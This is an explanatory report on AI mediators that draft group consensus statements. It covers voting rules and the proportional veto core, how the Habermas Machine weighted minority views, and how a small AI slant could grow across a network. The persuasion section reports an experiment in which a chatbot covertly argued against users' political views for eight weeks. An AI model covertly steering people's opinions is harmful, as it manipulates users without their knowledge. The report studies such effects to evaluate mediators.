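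Formally, let n people choose among drafts, and let μ(S) be the share of all drafts that belong to a set S. A coalition T blocks a draft x if there is a set S such that every member of T prefers every draft in S to x, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n

In the example, the three supporters are 60% of the group, so they can block a draft only if they prefer more than 40% of the five drafts to it, which means at least three. They prefer a, b and c to d, and four drafts to e, so they block d and e. They can't block c, because they prefer only two drafts to it. The two opponents can block a draft only if they prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it, which means at least four. They prefer four drafts to a, so they block it, but they prefer only three to b. A coalition with members from both camps can't block anything, because the two camps disagree about every pair of drafts. The core therefore contains b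 and c.

A group can reach the core by having four of the five people take turns, each removing the remaining draft they like least. If two of the four come from each camp, they remove e, d, a and b, which leaves c. If three are supporters and one is an opponent, they remove e, d, c and a, which leaves b. The order of turns doesn't affect which draft is left.

The core often contains several drafts, so a group may still need another rule to choose one. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the draft with the highest Borda score, which is b here. A group more concerned about its least satisfied member would choose c.

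The number of drafts a lone dissenter can block depends on how many there are. In a group of five, one person can't block any of five drafts, but can block their three least favorite out of sixteen. Two like-minded people can block six of the sixteen.

The core is attractive because its guarantee covers every group and every question. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine's record with minorities, by contrast, is only an average.

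### The same group with different drafts

Now suppose the model drops d and e and writes three slightly different wordings of a. The three supporters rank the drafts a1 > a2 > a3 > b > c, and the two opponents again rank them in reverse.

By the same arithmetic, the three block the last two drafts in their ranking, b and c, and the two block a1, which leaves a2 and a3 in the core. The minority has used its veto to replace one call for votes at 16 in every election with another that is almost identical. The compromise, which was in the core before, has dropped out even though nobody's opinion has changed.

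| Rule | Choice from a, b, c, d, e | Choice from a1, a2, a3, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | a | a1 |
| Schulze | a | a1 |
| Least satisfied member, by rank | c | a3 |
| Proportional veto core | b or c | a2 or a3 |

If the model had written only one version of a, the drafts would be a, b and c, and the core would contain only b. Two extra versions of a, the majority's favourite, are enough to remove b. Chooi and colleagues deliberately let the number of similar drafts count so that a coalition of more than 1% of voters can block a rare insult. This also favours whichever side the model writes more drafts for, so the guarantee is only as neutral as the set of drafts.

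A rule that protected the least satisfied person using ratings instead of ranks would do better here. It would choose the draft whose lowest rating was highest. If people's ratings of b and c stayed the same, that would still be c, however many copies of a the model added. But the rule would require comparing different people's ratings, which the 2024 system used rankings to avoid.

Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Their suggestions include a model trained specially for the purpose and a base model, which has had only pretraining. They suggest base models because there is some evidence that these are more politically moderate than models with further training. In their own experiments, they picked people at random and had an LLM write a statement from each person's perspective.

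That last method could easily produce the second slate, even though it sounds fair. With one draft for each of the five people, three would come from the majority and two from the minority. If nobody's personal draft is a compromise, proportional drafting combined with a proportional veto lets the minority choose only among the majority's versions. The minority can get more than that only if somebody writes b or c.

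### Guarantees for an unlimited number of drafts

A model can always write another draft, so Chooi and colleagues extended the core to cover everything it might write. In their version, μ(S) is the probability that the model's next draft belongs to S, and a coalition must clear a slightly higher bar:

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Without the slack ε, every draft could be blocked, because there are endlessly many possible drafts and there might always be another that everyone likes a little better. A statement's critical ε, the smallest slack at which no coalition can block it, measures its quality, and zero is best.

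For any positive ε, the drafts that survive provably make up at least a share ε of the model's output. At ε = 0.05, sixty drafts therefore have at least a 95% chance of including a survivor, so the Habermas Machine's sixty-four would be just enough.

Identifying the survivor is much harder. Chooi and colleagues propose sampling a large number of drafts, then repeatedly picking a random person to strike out the one they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, which is useful for a city or a country, but it grows roughly with 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many drafts, and they proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 48,000 drafts and nearly as many decisions to strike one out. A public consultation could only get that many decisions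 by having a model predict them.

Much smaller numbers were enough in their simulations. For each of six American political topics, they took 100 invented personas from a collection based partly on census data. The LLM gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona, then ranked all 100 statements on each persona's behalf. Each voting rule chose one statement from a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, and the researchers judged that choice against the full set. This table gives the average critical ε for the most familiar of the polarising topics and for one of the less polarising ones.

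| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

Veto by consumption is a version of the striking-out procedure in which everyone wears down their least favourite drafts at the same time. Its designers built it to find the core, so its first place is less informative than how the other rules compare. Schulze did several times worse than veto by consumption, but its winners on abortion missed the standard by only about one percentage point on average. Counting first choices did worse than picking a statement at random.

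The preferences were synthetic, since one model wrote the statements, simulated the voters and ranked the statements for them. Real people may have stranger or more stubborn preferences. The voting rules came out in the same order on a public collection of real preference data, but those data were not about group statements.

Chooi and colleagues also asked an LLM to write a common-ground statement itself. Told only that the topic was abortion, it did well with a mixed population, scoring 0.0103 (lower is better), about the same as Schulze. When they repeated the test with only conservative personas, its score rose to 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a random statement. Describing the sampled voters to the model lowered the score to 0.1065, while veto by consumption scored 0.0013. A chatbot asked to find common ground seems to look for the general public's, and so it serves a group that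 differs from the general public less well.

Other evidence suggests that the voting rule may matter less than the source of the drafts. On the Habermolt platform, Low and colleagues took the same agents' rankings and replaced Schulze with Bradley–Terry, a statistical method that estimates each statement's strength from pairwise comparisons. The rate at which the winning statements beat a plain summary fell by only five percentage points with either LLM judge. Having a single model write the drafts changed that rate much more. But these figures pool all the agents, so they might not reveal a rule that consistently serves the same few agents badly.

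### Writing for the worst-off member

All of these rules choose among finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a rule while the text is being written. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt one copy of a model with each participant's opinion, so that Asha's copy gives high probabilities to words that fit her view and Carol's to words that fit hers. The system then looks for the text X that maximises

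W(X) = min over i of Σ log πᵢ(next token, given the text so far)

where πᵢ is the probability that person i's copy gives to each token, and the sum runs over the whole text. Taking the minimum means that only the person whom the text fits worst affects its score.

Choosing the best token at each step would encourage evasive writing, because an empty word is the safest choice when every informative one puts somebody off. Blair and Larson therefore have the system look ahead. In one version, it examines every continuation a few tokens long before committing to the next token. In the other, called beam search, it keeps several promising openings and extends them in parallel. A sentence can then begin with a point that Carol dislikes if a qualification a few words later makes up for it. A model polishes the final text, so the group doesn't read exactly the words that the search selected.

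Blair and Larson's main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on three questions and sets of opinions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely a text is according to a model, and reported the highest figure among the participants' copies of the model, where lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87 and the look-ahead method 4.18. Choosing the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine built from the same Llama model gave 9.67. The original machine's statements scored 15.69, though Blair and Larson acknowledge that this may be because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote them.

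Perplexity is a weak stand-in for approval. The search optimised the same measure that was used to compare the methods, and the same model wrote and scored the statements. Blair and Larson found a positive but "somewhat low" correlation between a similar measure and 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The measure may also favour predictable prose. In a single run with 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search scored 3.29 with a statement about better infrastructure and a community that welcomes everyone. The prompted Habermas Machine scored 14.08 with one that mentioned traffic cameras, tenants' rights and refugees.

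A follow-up on five questions used Gemma 2 9B to write the statements, Llama to measure their perplexity, and GPT-4.1 to rank the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the worst rank that GPT-4.1 gave on any participant's behalf, averaged over the tests.

| Method | Perplexity, worst-off participant | Worst rank out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.58 | 3.33 |
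| Best of 10 drafts | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Look-ahead search | 8.49 | 5.80 |

When an outside judge scores the statements, beam search has almost no advantage over the Habermas Machine, and the look-ahead method does worse than it. The simplest method did best. It writes fifty drafts, scores each by how well it fits the person it fits worst, and keeps the draft with the highest score. This supports the rule of favoring the least satisfied person more than it supports applying that rule during the writing itself. No human participant has yet judged the results.

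Blair and Larson also describe a fair lottery over statements. If each person controls an equal share of the probability, two people in five control 40% of it. The lottery is in what economists call the core if no coalition could use its share to make some of its members better off without making other members worse off. Blair and Larson find such a lottery by maximising the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. This is a strong guarantee before the draw, but the draw selects only one statement, which may be the one the minority likes least.

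### Several statements instead of one

A mediator could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing several statements instead of a single winner, as generative social choice does. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe the method in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. To represent n people with k statements, an LLM writes a statement designed to satisfy a group of n/k people as well as possible. The n/k people predicted to support it most then count as represented. The system sets them aside and repeats the process with everyone else until it has k statements.

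With two statements for the five people in the example, it would write statement a for the three and then statement e for the two. Nobody has to accept a text they dislike, and the minority's position appears in its own words.

The method is proven to produce a list that satisfies a form of justified representation. Roughly, no group of at least n/k people can all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the list. As with the clustering method for defining sides, the guarantee depends on k. When k is 2, two people in five are too small a group to be covered, although the procedure happens to serve them here. The proof also assumes that the LLM finds the best statement for each group, and Blair and Larson object that nobody can check how the model interprets that instruction. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also objects, on practical grounds,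 that the writing step takes many calls to an LLM.

Participants may not notice the guarantee's benefit. According to Revel and Pénigaud, people in the original study liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full procedure. The guarantee could still be useful, since it is meant for cases where a simple prompt would leave a group out. The more basic limitation is that a list containing a and e represents both camps without identifying anything they share, whereas the Habermas Machine's designers wanted to find common ground.

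### Ranking by approval across clusters

Polis, an online platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014, looks for shared ground without writing any text itself. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The platform then groups people who vote similarly. Taiwan used it to gather opinions on how to regulate Uber.

Polis can rank statements by their approval across these clusters, so that a statement ranks high only if every cluster tends to support it. If everyone in the five-person example approved of their top three drafts, a and b would have unanimous support in one cluster and none in the other. Only c would have support in both. The larger cluster can't win by outnumbering the smaller one, so this method is similar to maximum equal approval.

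Revel and Pénigaud illustrate the drawback of ranking statements by their support across groups. In one example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second ranks higher because its support is more even across the parties, although most people in each party don't approve of it. In a more extreme case, 100 Democrats all agree with each other, and so do 100 Republicans, except that one person from each party holds the same unusual opinion. That opinion has support in both parties, so the ranking could present it as common ground for all 200 people. Requiring a minimum level of approval would prevent this, but somebody has to set the minimum.

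The ranking also protects only the clusters that the software finds. If a minority is too small or scattered to form its own cluster, the software counts its members as part of a larger one. The veto core gives blocking power to any group of people who share enough preferences, even if no one has identified the group.

Community Notes, the system that X uses to choose which fact-checking notes to display, replaces clusters with a continuous scale. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, it models the vote of user u on note n as

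v = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here m is a constant, iᵤ reflects how generous the user is, and fᵤfₙ reflects how well the note matches the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness of the note itself. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its support and iₙ stays low. Revel and Pénigaud suspect that the calculation tends to sort people into opposing camps even if their votes contain no such division. A mediator that used this method might then try to balance sides that the calculation had partly created.

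### What the mathematics can settle

The five-person example proves that no rule can always elect a draft that beats all the others and also always stay within the core. Draft a beats every rival by majority vote, but the minority can block it under the proportional veto, so it lies outside the core. A designer who promises a group both properties is mistaken, and better language models will not make both possible.

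Other conflicts can be avoided. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) finds a tension between the voting rules people had used for the core and those they had used for proportional representation, then reconciles the two guarantees. Mathematicians can also work out how many drafts a guarantee requires and how adding three copies of the same draft affects it.

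They can't settle which guarantee the two opponents are owed. The three supporters could fairly ask why two people should be able to block a statement that most of the group prefers. Chooi and colleagues answer that a text can't claim to express common ground if a sizeable minority ranks it near the bottom. The argument is persuasive about what "common ground" means, but it would persuade fewer people if the group were deciding what the law should be. Someone who accepts it still has to choose between b, which gives the majority most of what it wants, and c, which treats the camps alike and leaves the voting age undecided.

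## What happens to majority and minority views during mediation

The Schulze method guarantees little to a minority facing a united majority, so evidence of how the Habermas Machine treats minorities has to come from its use. Tessler and colleagues tested the mediator, which was built on Chinchilla, with groups of up to five people in Britain. They gathered their data between January and August 2023 and published the results in October 2024. Newer models might do better or worse.

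### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each one the group liked best. On each question, the other members read one statement from their mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

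Length explains part of this. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, even though the researchers had revised the mediators' instructions several times to get longer statements. Longer statements did better on every measure. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's and the amateurs' statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. There was no statistically significant difference on the qualities that matter most to a minority, which were whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. The paper's abstract calls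 the machine's statements more "unbiased", which seems to rest on the ratings for expressing the writer's own opinion.

The contest did leave out the critique stage, so it tested only the machine's first attempt.

### Opinions and statements on one line

The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used embeddings of 768 numbers each. For each question, they embedded two short reference texts, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." and its opposite. The straight line between these two points runs from disagreement to agreement, and any other text has a closest point on it. If v is the text's embedding, a the "agree" reference and d the "disagree" reference, the text's position is

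position = (v − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

The score measures a text's position along the line from "disagree" (0) to "agree" (1). It ignores everything else about the text, including most of its reasons and its tone.

Positions calculated from participants' paragraphs correlated at 0.64 with the ratings those participants had given on an agree–disagree scale. This shows that the line measures something real, but the positions account for only 41% of the variation in the ratings.

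The researchers then treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights adding up to 1, and estimated the best-fitting weights separately for each kind of split, such as four against one or three against two. They added up the minority members' weights for each split and averaged the totals. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their combined weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 (plausible range about 0.30 to 0.42) in the statements revised after critiques.

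Suppose the majority's opinions are at 0.8 on the line and the minority's are at 0.2. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the first statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts the revised statement at about 0.58. Critiques move the statement slightly towards the minority, but it stays closer to the majority.

Whether this is neutral depends on the definition. If the mediator should treat people equally, 0.29 is exactly right and 0.36 slightly favours the minority. If it should treat sides equally, both figures are too low, because each of the two sides should get 0.5. Tessler and colleagues' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision then takes those objections into account.

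Giving dissenters more weight doesn't seem to have reduced support for the revised statements much. In the three main cohorts (1,692 people in total), participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might simply favour the later text after working on it, so the researchers ran a separate experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, then compared statements from a machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. They ranked the statements informed by critiques higher.

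We can tell little about what a statement contains from its position on the line. "We disagree about whether 16 is old enough to vote", "The voting age should be fair" and "The voting age should be 17" could all fall near the middle, although the first describes the disagreement, the second evades it and the third is a compromise that perhaps nobody wants. A statement can also have a good position without including Ben's worry about parents.

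### What an average can hide

The minority weights are averages over hundreds of discussions, so they don't guarantee fair weighting in any particular group. For example, ten groups might each split three to two. If five statements give the two dissenters a combined weight of 0.8 and the other five give them none, the average is 0.4, which matches their share of the members. Yet five statements would have ignored the minority, and the other five would have given the majority too little weight.

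Tessler and colleagues report that 96% of the group statements fell between the most opposed and the most favourable opinion in the group, so few were more extreme than every member's view, at least on this measure. But a statement can fall within that range and still be one-sided, for example if it simply repeats the majority's position. The house-price statement from 2022, which copied a supporter's paragraph and dropped the opponent's argument, would probably have fallen within the range.

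The averages are still useful, because a machine that regularly ignored dissenters could not have produced an average weight of 0.29 unless it overcompensated just as regularly elsewhere, and nothing in the design would lead it to do that. More likely, most statements were roughly proportional and some were far off. The number that were far off matters a great deal to a minority that will use the system once, but an average doesn't show that number.

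### How participants' opinions moved

So far this concerns the text. Participants also changed their minds, and they did so unevenly.

Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured the gap in each group between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The gap is 60 percentage points in a group split four to one and 20 in a group split three to two. In the main cohorts, it grew by about eight points on average. One person crossing to the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average change equals one such crossing in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

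Reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. In a further 75 groups, 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and the gap stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the main cohorts also wrote critiques and these groups didn't. But groups with human mediators didn't write critiques either, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won. The convergence may therefore come from having a mediator propose a shared text, whether a person or an AI writes it.

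About 77% of the 1,047 discussions in the main cohorts began with people on both sides. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of these, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This modest drift towards the majority is unlikely to be due to chance. If people switched sides at random, majorities would tend to shrink, because they have more members to lose.

The drift could still have an innocent cause, because three people usually think of more arguments than two, and some of those arguments will be good. The drift could also come from a wish to agree with the group, or from a statement that presented the majority's case in better prose. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

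Participants' accounts suggest that many accepted the group's text without feeling that they had changed their minds. In 60.3% of rounds they reported no change of view, and in 30.1% they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Some may have found that the machine put their existing view better than they had, and others may have moved without noticing. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, which is reassuring, but only about pressure that people can feel.

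In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that an AI's perceived neutrality is itself a risk, because people who expect a machine to be impartial may examine its statements less critically. Participants in the 2024 study knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Sætra also objects that the researchers didn't measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed. If Carol moves towards Asha's position, the ratings can't show whether she came to respect Asha's reasons or just accepted a compromise in wording.

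### Shifts in the citizens' assembly

The main cohorts discussed many different questions, so it would have been hard to see whether opinion on any one issue moved consistently. Tessler and colleagues also ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of the nine.

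| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three issues. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant.

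On both asylum and national pride, a minority position gained majority support, so the machine did not just strengthen what most people already believed. A simple left-wing slant doesn't explain the results well either, because support for national pride increased.

However, all five shifts were towards agreeing with the proposed position. A model that tends to write affirmatively could produce that pattern. Gemma 3 12B showed this tendency when it edited Twitter posts, pushing them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Chinchilla is a different model with different training, and five shifts in the same direction could easily be a coincidence, but the pattern makes it important to check whether the statements themselves favoured one side.

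### The test for tilted statements

For each group and question, Tessler and colleagues calculated the share of group statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether groups with a higher share also had more members who moved towards agreement. The relationship was not statistically significant (slope = 0.11, standard error = 0.07, p = 0.152). The article's summary says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

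The test doesn't support a conclusion that firm. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, which includes zero but also effects large enough to matter. On the scale that the researchers describe, a slope of 0.11 means that if one group's statements all leaned towards agreement and another's all leaned away, the share of people moving towards agreement would be 11 percentage points higher in the first group. A slope of 0.25 would mean 25 points, or more than one person in a group of five. Real groups will have differed less than this, so the effect on the assembly as a whole would be smaller, though it could still be substantial.

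Several features of the test also make a real effect harder to find. The test records only which side of the median a statement falls on, so a statement just past the median counts the same as a strongly tilted one. The positions are noisy measurements, and such noise usually pulls an estimated slope towards zero. And because the test compares groups with one another, it can't detect a tilt that all of them shared. If every statement about asylum had leaned equally towards easier entry, comparing the groups that discussed asylum would not have revealed it.

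The same limits apply to a companion test, in the main cohorts, of whether groups that received more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. The slope was 0.058, again with a standard error of 0.07, giving an interval of about −0.08 to 0.20. Neither result is evidence that the machine's statements shifted anyone's views. An experiment that deliberately tilted some groups' statements would be much more informative.

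### How a small tilt could grow

A bias too small to detect in one session might still matter if people encountered it repeatedly. Alongside their experiment on edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this effect in social networks by adapting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence one another's opinions.

Every person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of that starting opinion and the opinions they encounter from others:

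new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion encountered

The number λ is the person's stubbornness. The average can give some acquaintances more weight than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI that alters each opinion x before anyone else encounters it:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards ν, more strongly when m is smaller. If ν is 0.5, the AI makes everyone's opinion more moderate. If ν is 0.7, it treats a mildly favourable opinion as neutral and shifts a balanced text towards the favourable side.

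Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with a stubbornness of 0.2, m at 0.9 and the neutral point at 0.7. One pass through the AI turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.52, a tilt that few readers would notice. After the first round, people hold an opinion of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52, or 0.516. They then express that opinion, the AI pulls it up again, and the next two rounds give 0.528 and 0.536. The process settles at the opinion x that no longer changes:

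x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

The solution is x = 0.156 / 0.28, or about 0.557. The population has moved from perfect balance at 0.5 to one side of the question, a shift of 0.057, which is almost three times the 0.02 that the AI added in a single pass.

Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average opinion moves by the one-pass bias multiplied by

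(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. If stubbornness (λ) rises to 0.5, the multiplier falls to 0.91, so the network slightly dampens the bias. As stubbornness approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 10, and everyone ends up close to 0.7, the AI's neutral point.

The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using AI biases estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of the users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-pass bias. The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one. An AI's bias can therefore work against a majority as well as for it. The 8.9 multiple may make the shift seem larger than it was, since a ratio can be high just because the one-pass bias was tiny.

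One session with the Habermas Machine has a single round of critique, so it involves far less repetition than this. But using a mediator on a large population could add repetition. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. If each of the three levels added the tilt from the example, a balanced population would end with a statement at 0.554, even though nobody had changed their mind.

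The same arrangement could also lose a minority's view. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents are opposed, three at each table. If each table's statement gives their view proportional weight, it reaches the next level. If each table settles on the majority's position, the second level receives ten very similar statements, and no later vote or critique can recover what the 300 thought. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would at least let the opponents see where their view was dropped.

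### What persuasion experiments add

The network model assumes that people give the same weight to what they read in every round and never grow suspicious or bored. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) suggests that repeated slight pressure moves real people much less than the model implies. The experiment divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

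Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

This is evidence against the fear that a slight, persistent slant in everyday AI use will quietly transform public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about mediators. An economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use, whereas a mediated group discusses nothing else for a quarter of an hour. That makes mediation more like the open conversation, though it also resembles the covert condition because participants don't expect the mediator to argue for anything. The source of the influence also differs, since Velez and colleagues' participants heard arguments from a chatbot, while Carol would read a text presented as the views she shares with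 four other people.

People in groups adjust to AI-written text if there is enough of it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game in which the group tried to converge on a common description. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups, and the agents did most of the adapting. When agents were numerous, the people moved towards the agents' wording. Agreement was about as strong in both cases, so its strength did not show who had moved. The agents were playing a game about descriptions, not mediating a political dispute, but the high rates of agreement after mediation don't show who moved either.

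Even a large shift may not last. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026 who had earlier talked with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each session, so the rise from 39% to 51% on asylum could be mostly temporary. That would make mediation less worrying as a way of changing minds, but it wouldn't help a minority much if the group had already adopted the statement and acted on it.

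### Mediation outside Britain

All the participants in the Habermas Machine study lived in the UK and discussed British issues. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think their results depend on anything particular to Britain, but acknowledge they don't know whether the results would hold elsewhere.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, applied related methods to a much harder conflict. From April to July 2024, they worked with more than 100 peacebuilders, including Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinians living in Gaza and the West Bank. They combined LLMs with rounds of online dialogue and a ranking that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders.

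Reporting each side separately is better than reporting an overall average because it shows that neither side was outvoted. But this was a case study without a comparison group, and people who work for peace are unusually willing to look for common ground. It also wasn't an independent replication of the Habermas Machine study, since it used a different system and was co-written by Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's designers. It does show that AI-assisted mediation can work outside Britain with the right participants.

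Results also may not transfer from one population to another. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) tested one-to-one conversations with an AI and found that they increased empathy across cultures among Americans but not among Latin Americans, even though the Latin American participants used their native languages. A mediator with a similar disparity could be neutral on the issue but still serve some members of a mixed group better than others.

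Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. In the British experiments, everyone had agreed to use the machine, so the minority weights of 0.29 and 0.36 cover only dissenters who were willing to let an AI speak for the group. If scepticism about AI is linked to particular political views in a country, people with those views will make up a smaller share of the mediation than of the population.

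## How to test a mediator for bias

The results from the British experiments apply to one mediator, so anyone who builds another on a newer model has to test that one too. Researchers have tested LLM summaries of group opinions far more thoroughly than LLM mediation, so most available methods come from work on summaries.

### The DeliberationBank benchmark

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, the largest of these tests. For each of ten questions, researchers asked 300 Americans to write an opinion. Five were yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

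Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them, with six judges for each summary. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their own perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each judge also compared that summary with a second one.

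The researchers then trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgements. It takes one opinion and one summary and returns four scores between 0 and 1, where a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the five-point human rating scale. They used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs, all since superseded. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini, a difference of just over half a point on the human scale.

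To see how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, the open question about AI and one about the Trump administration's tariffs. They also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. With every model, those who said yes got lower representativeness scores than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, about two thirds of a rating point, but only about 0.02 on AI. The researchers think the gap was larger on tariffs because so few people felt outnumbered on that question, which made their views easier for a model to overlook.

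The researchers also tested for bias against a kind of minority that doesn't depend on feeling outnumbered. They used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual in meaning compared with others on the same side or topic. Across all ten original questions, these rare opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random as a control, the gap was only about 0.001, so the gap for rare opinions doesn't come from comparing a small set with a large one. The paper also reports that the gap for rare opinions was 34 times the random one, but this ratio makes the effect seem larger than it is, because a random set should have no gap.

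Most people who felt in the minority did not hold rare views. Of everyone who met either definition, fewer than 10% met both. Judging by the published figures, about 18 of the 1,000 people in the tariff sample met both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One person who felt in the minority had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and that more data was needed, as many others had. A different person, who used AI to help brew kombucha, gave a rare answer but didn't feel in the minority.

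Neither definition quite fits the minority that a voting rule can override. If three people want votes at 16 and Ben and Carol don't, Ben and Carol are in the minority, even if their reasons are ordinary and they believe most of the country agrees with them. Anyone testing a mediator would have to measure that minority separately.

### Why a neutral text can leave people out

On neutrality, the 18 models scored within about 0.02 of one another, or a sixth of a rating point. The spread on the other three qualities was 0.05 to 0.1. The close neutrality scores don't show that the models would be equally neutral mediators, because the human judges rated only whether the summary gave "a balanced and unbiased view of the issue", which a reader can judge from the wording alone.

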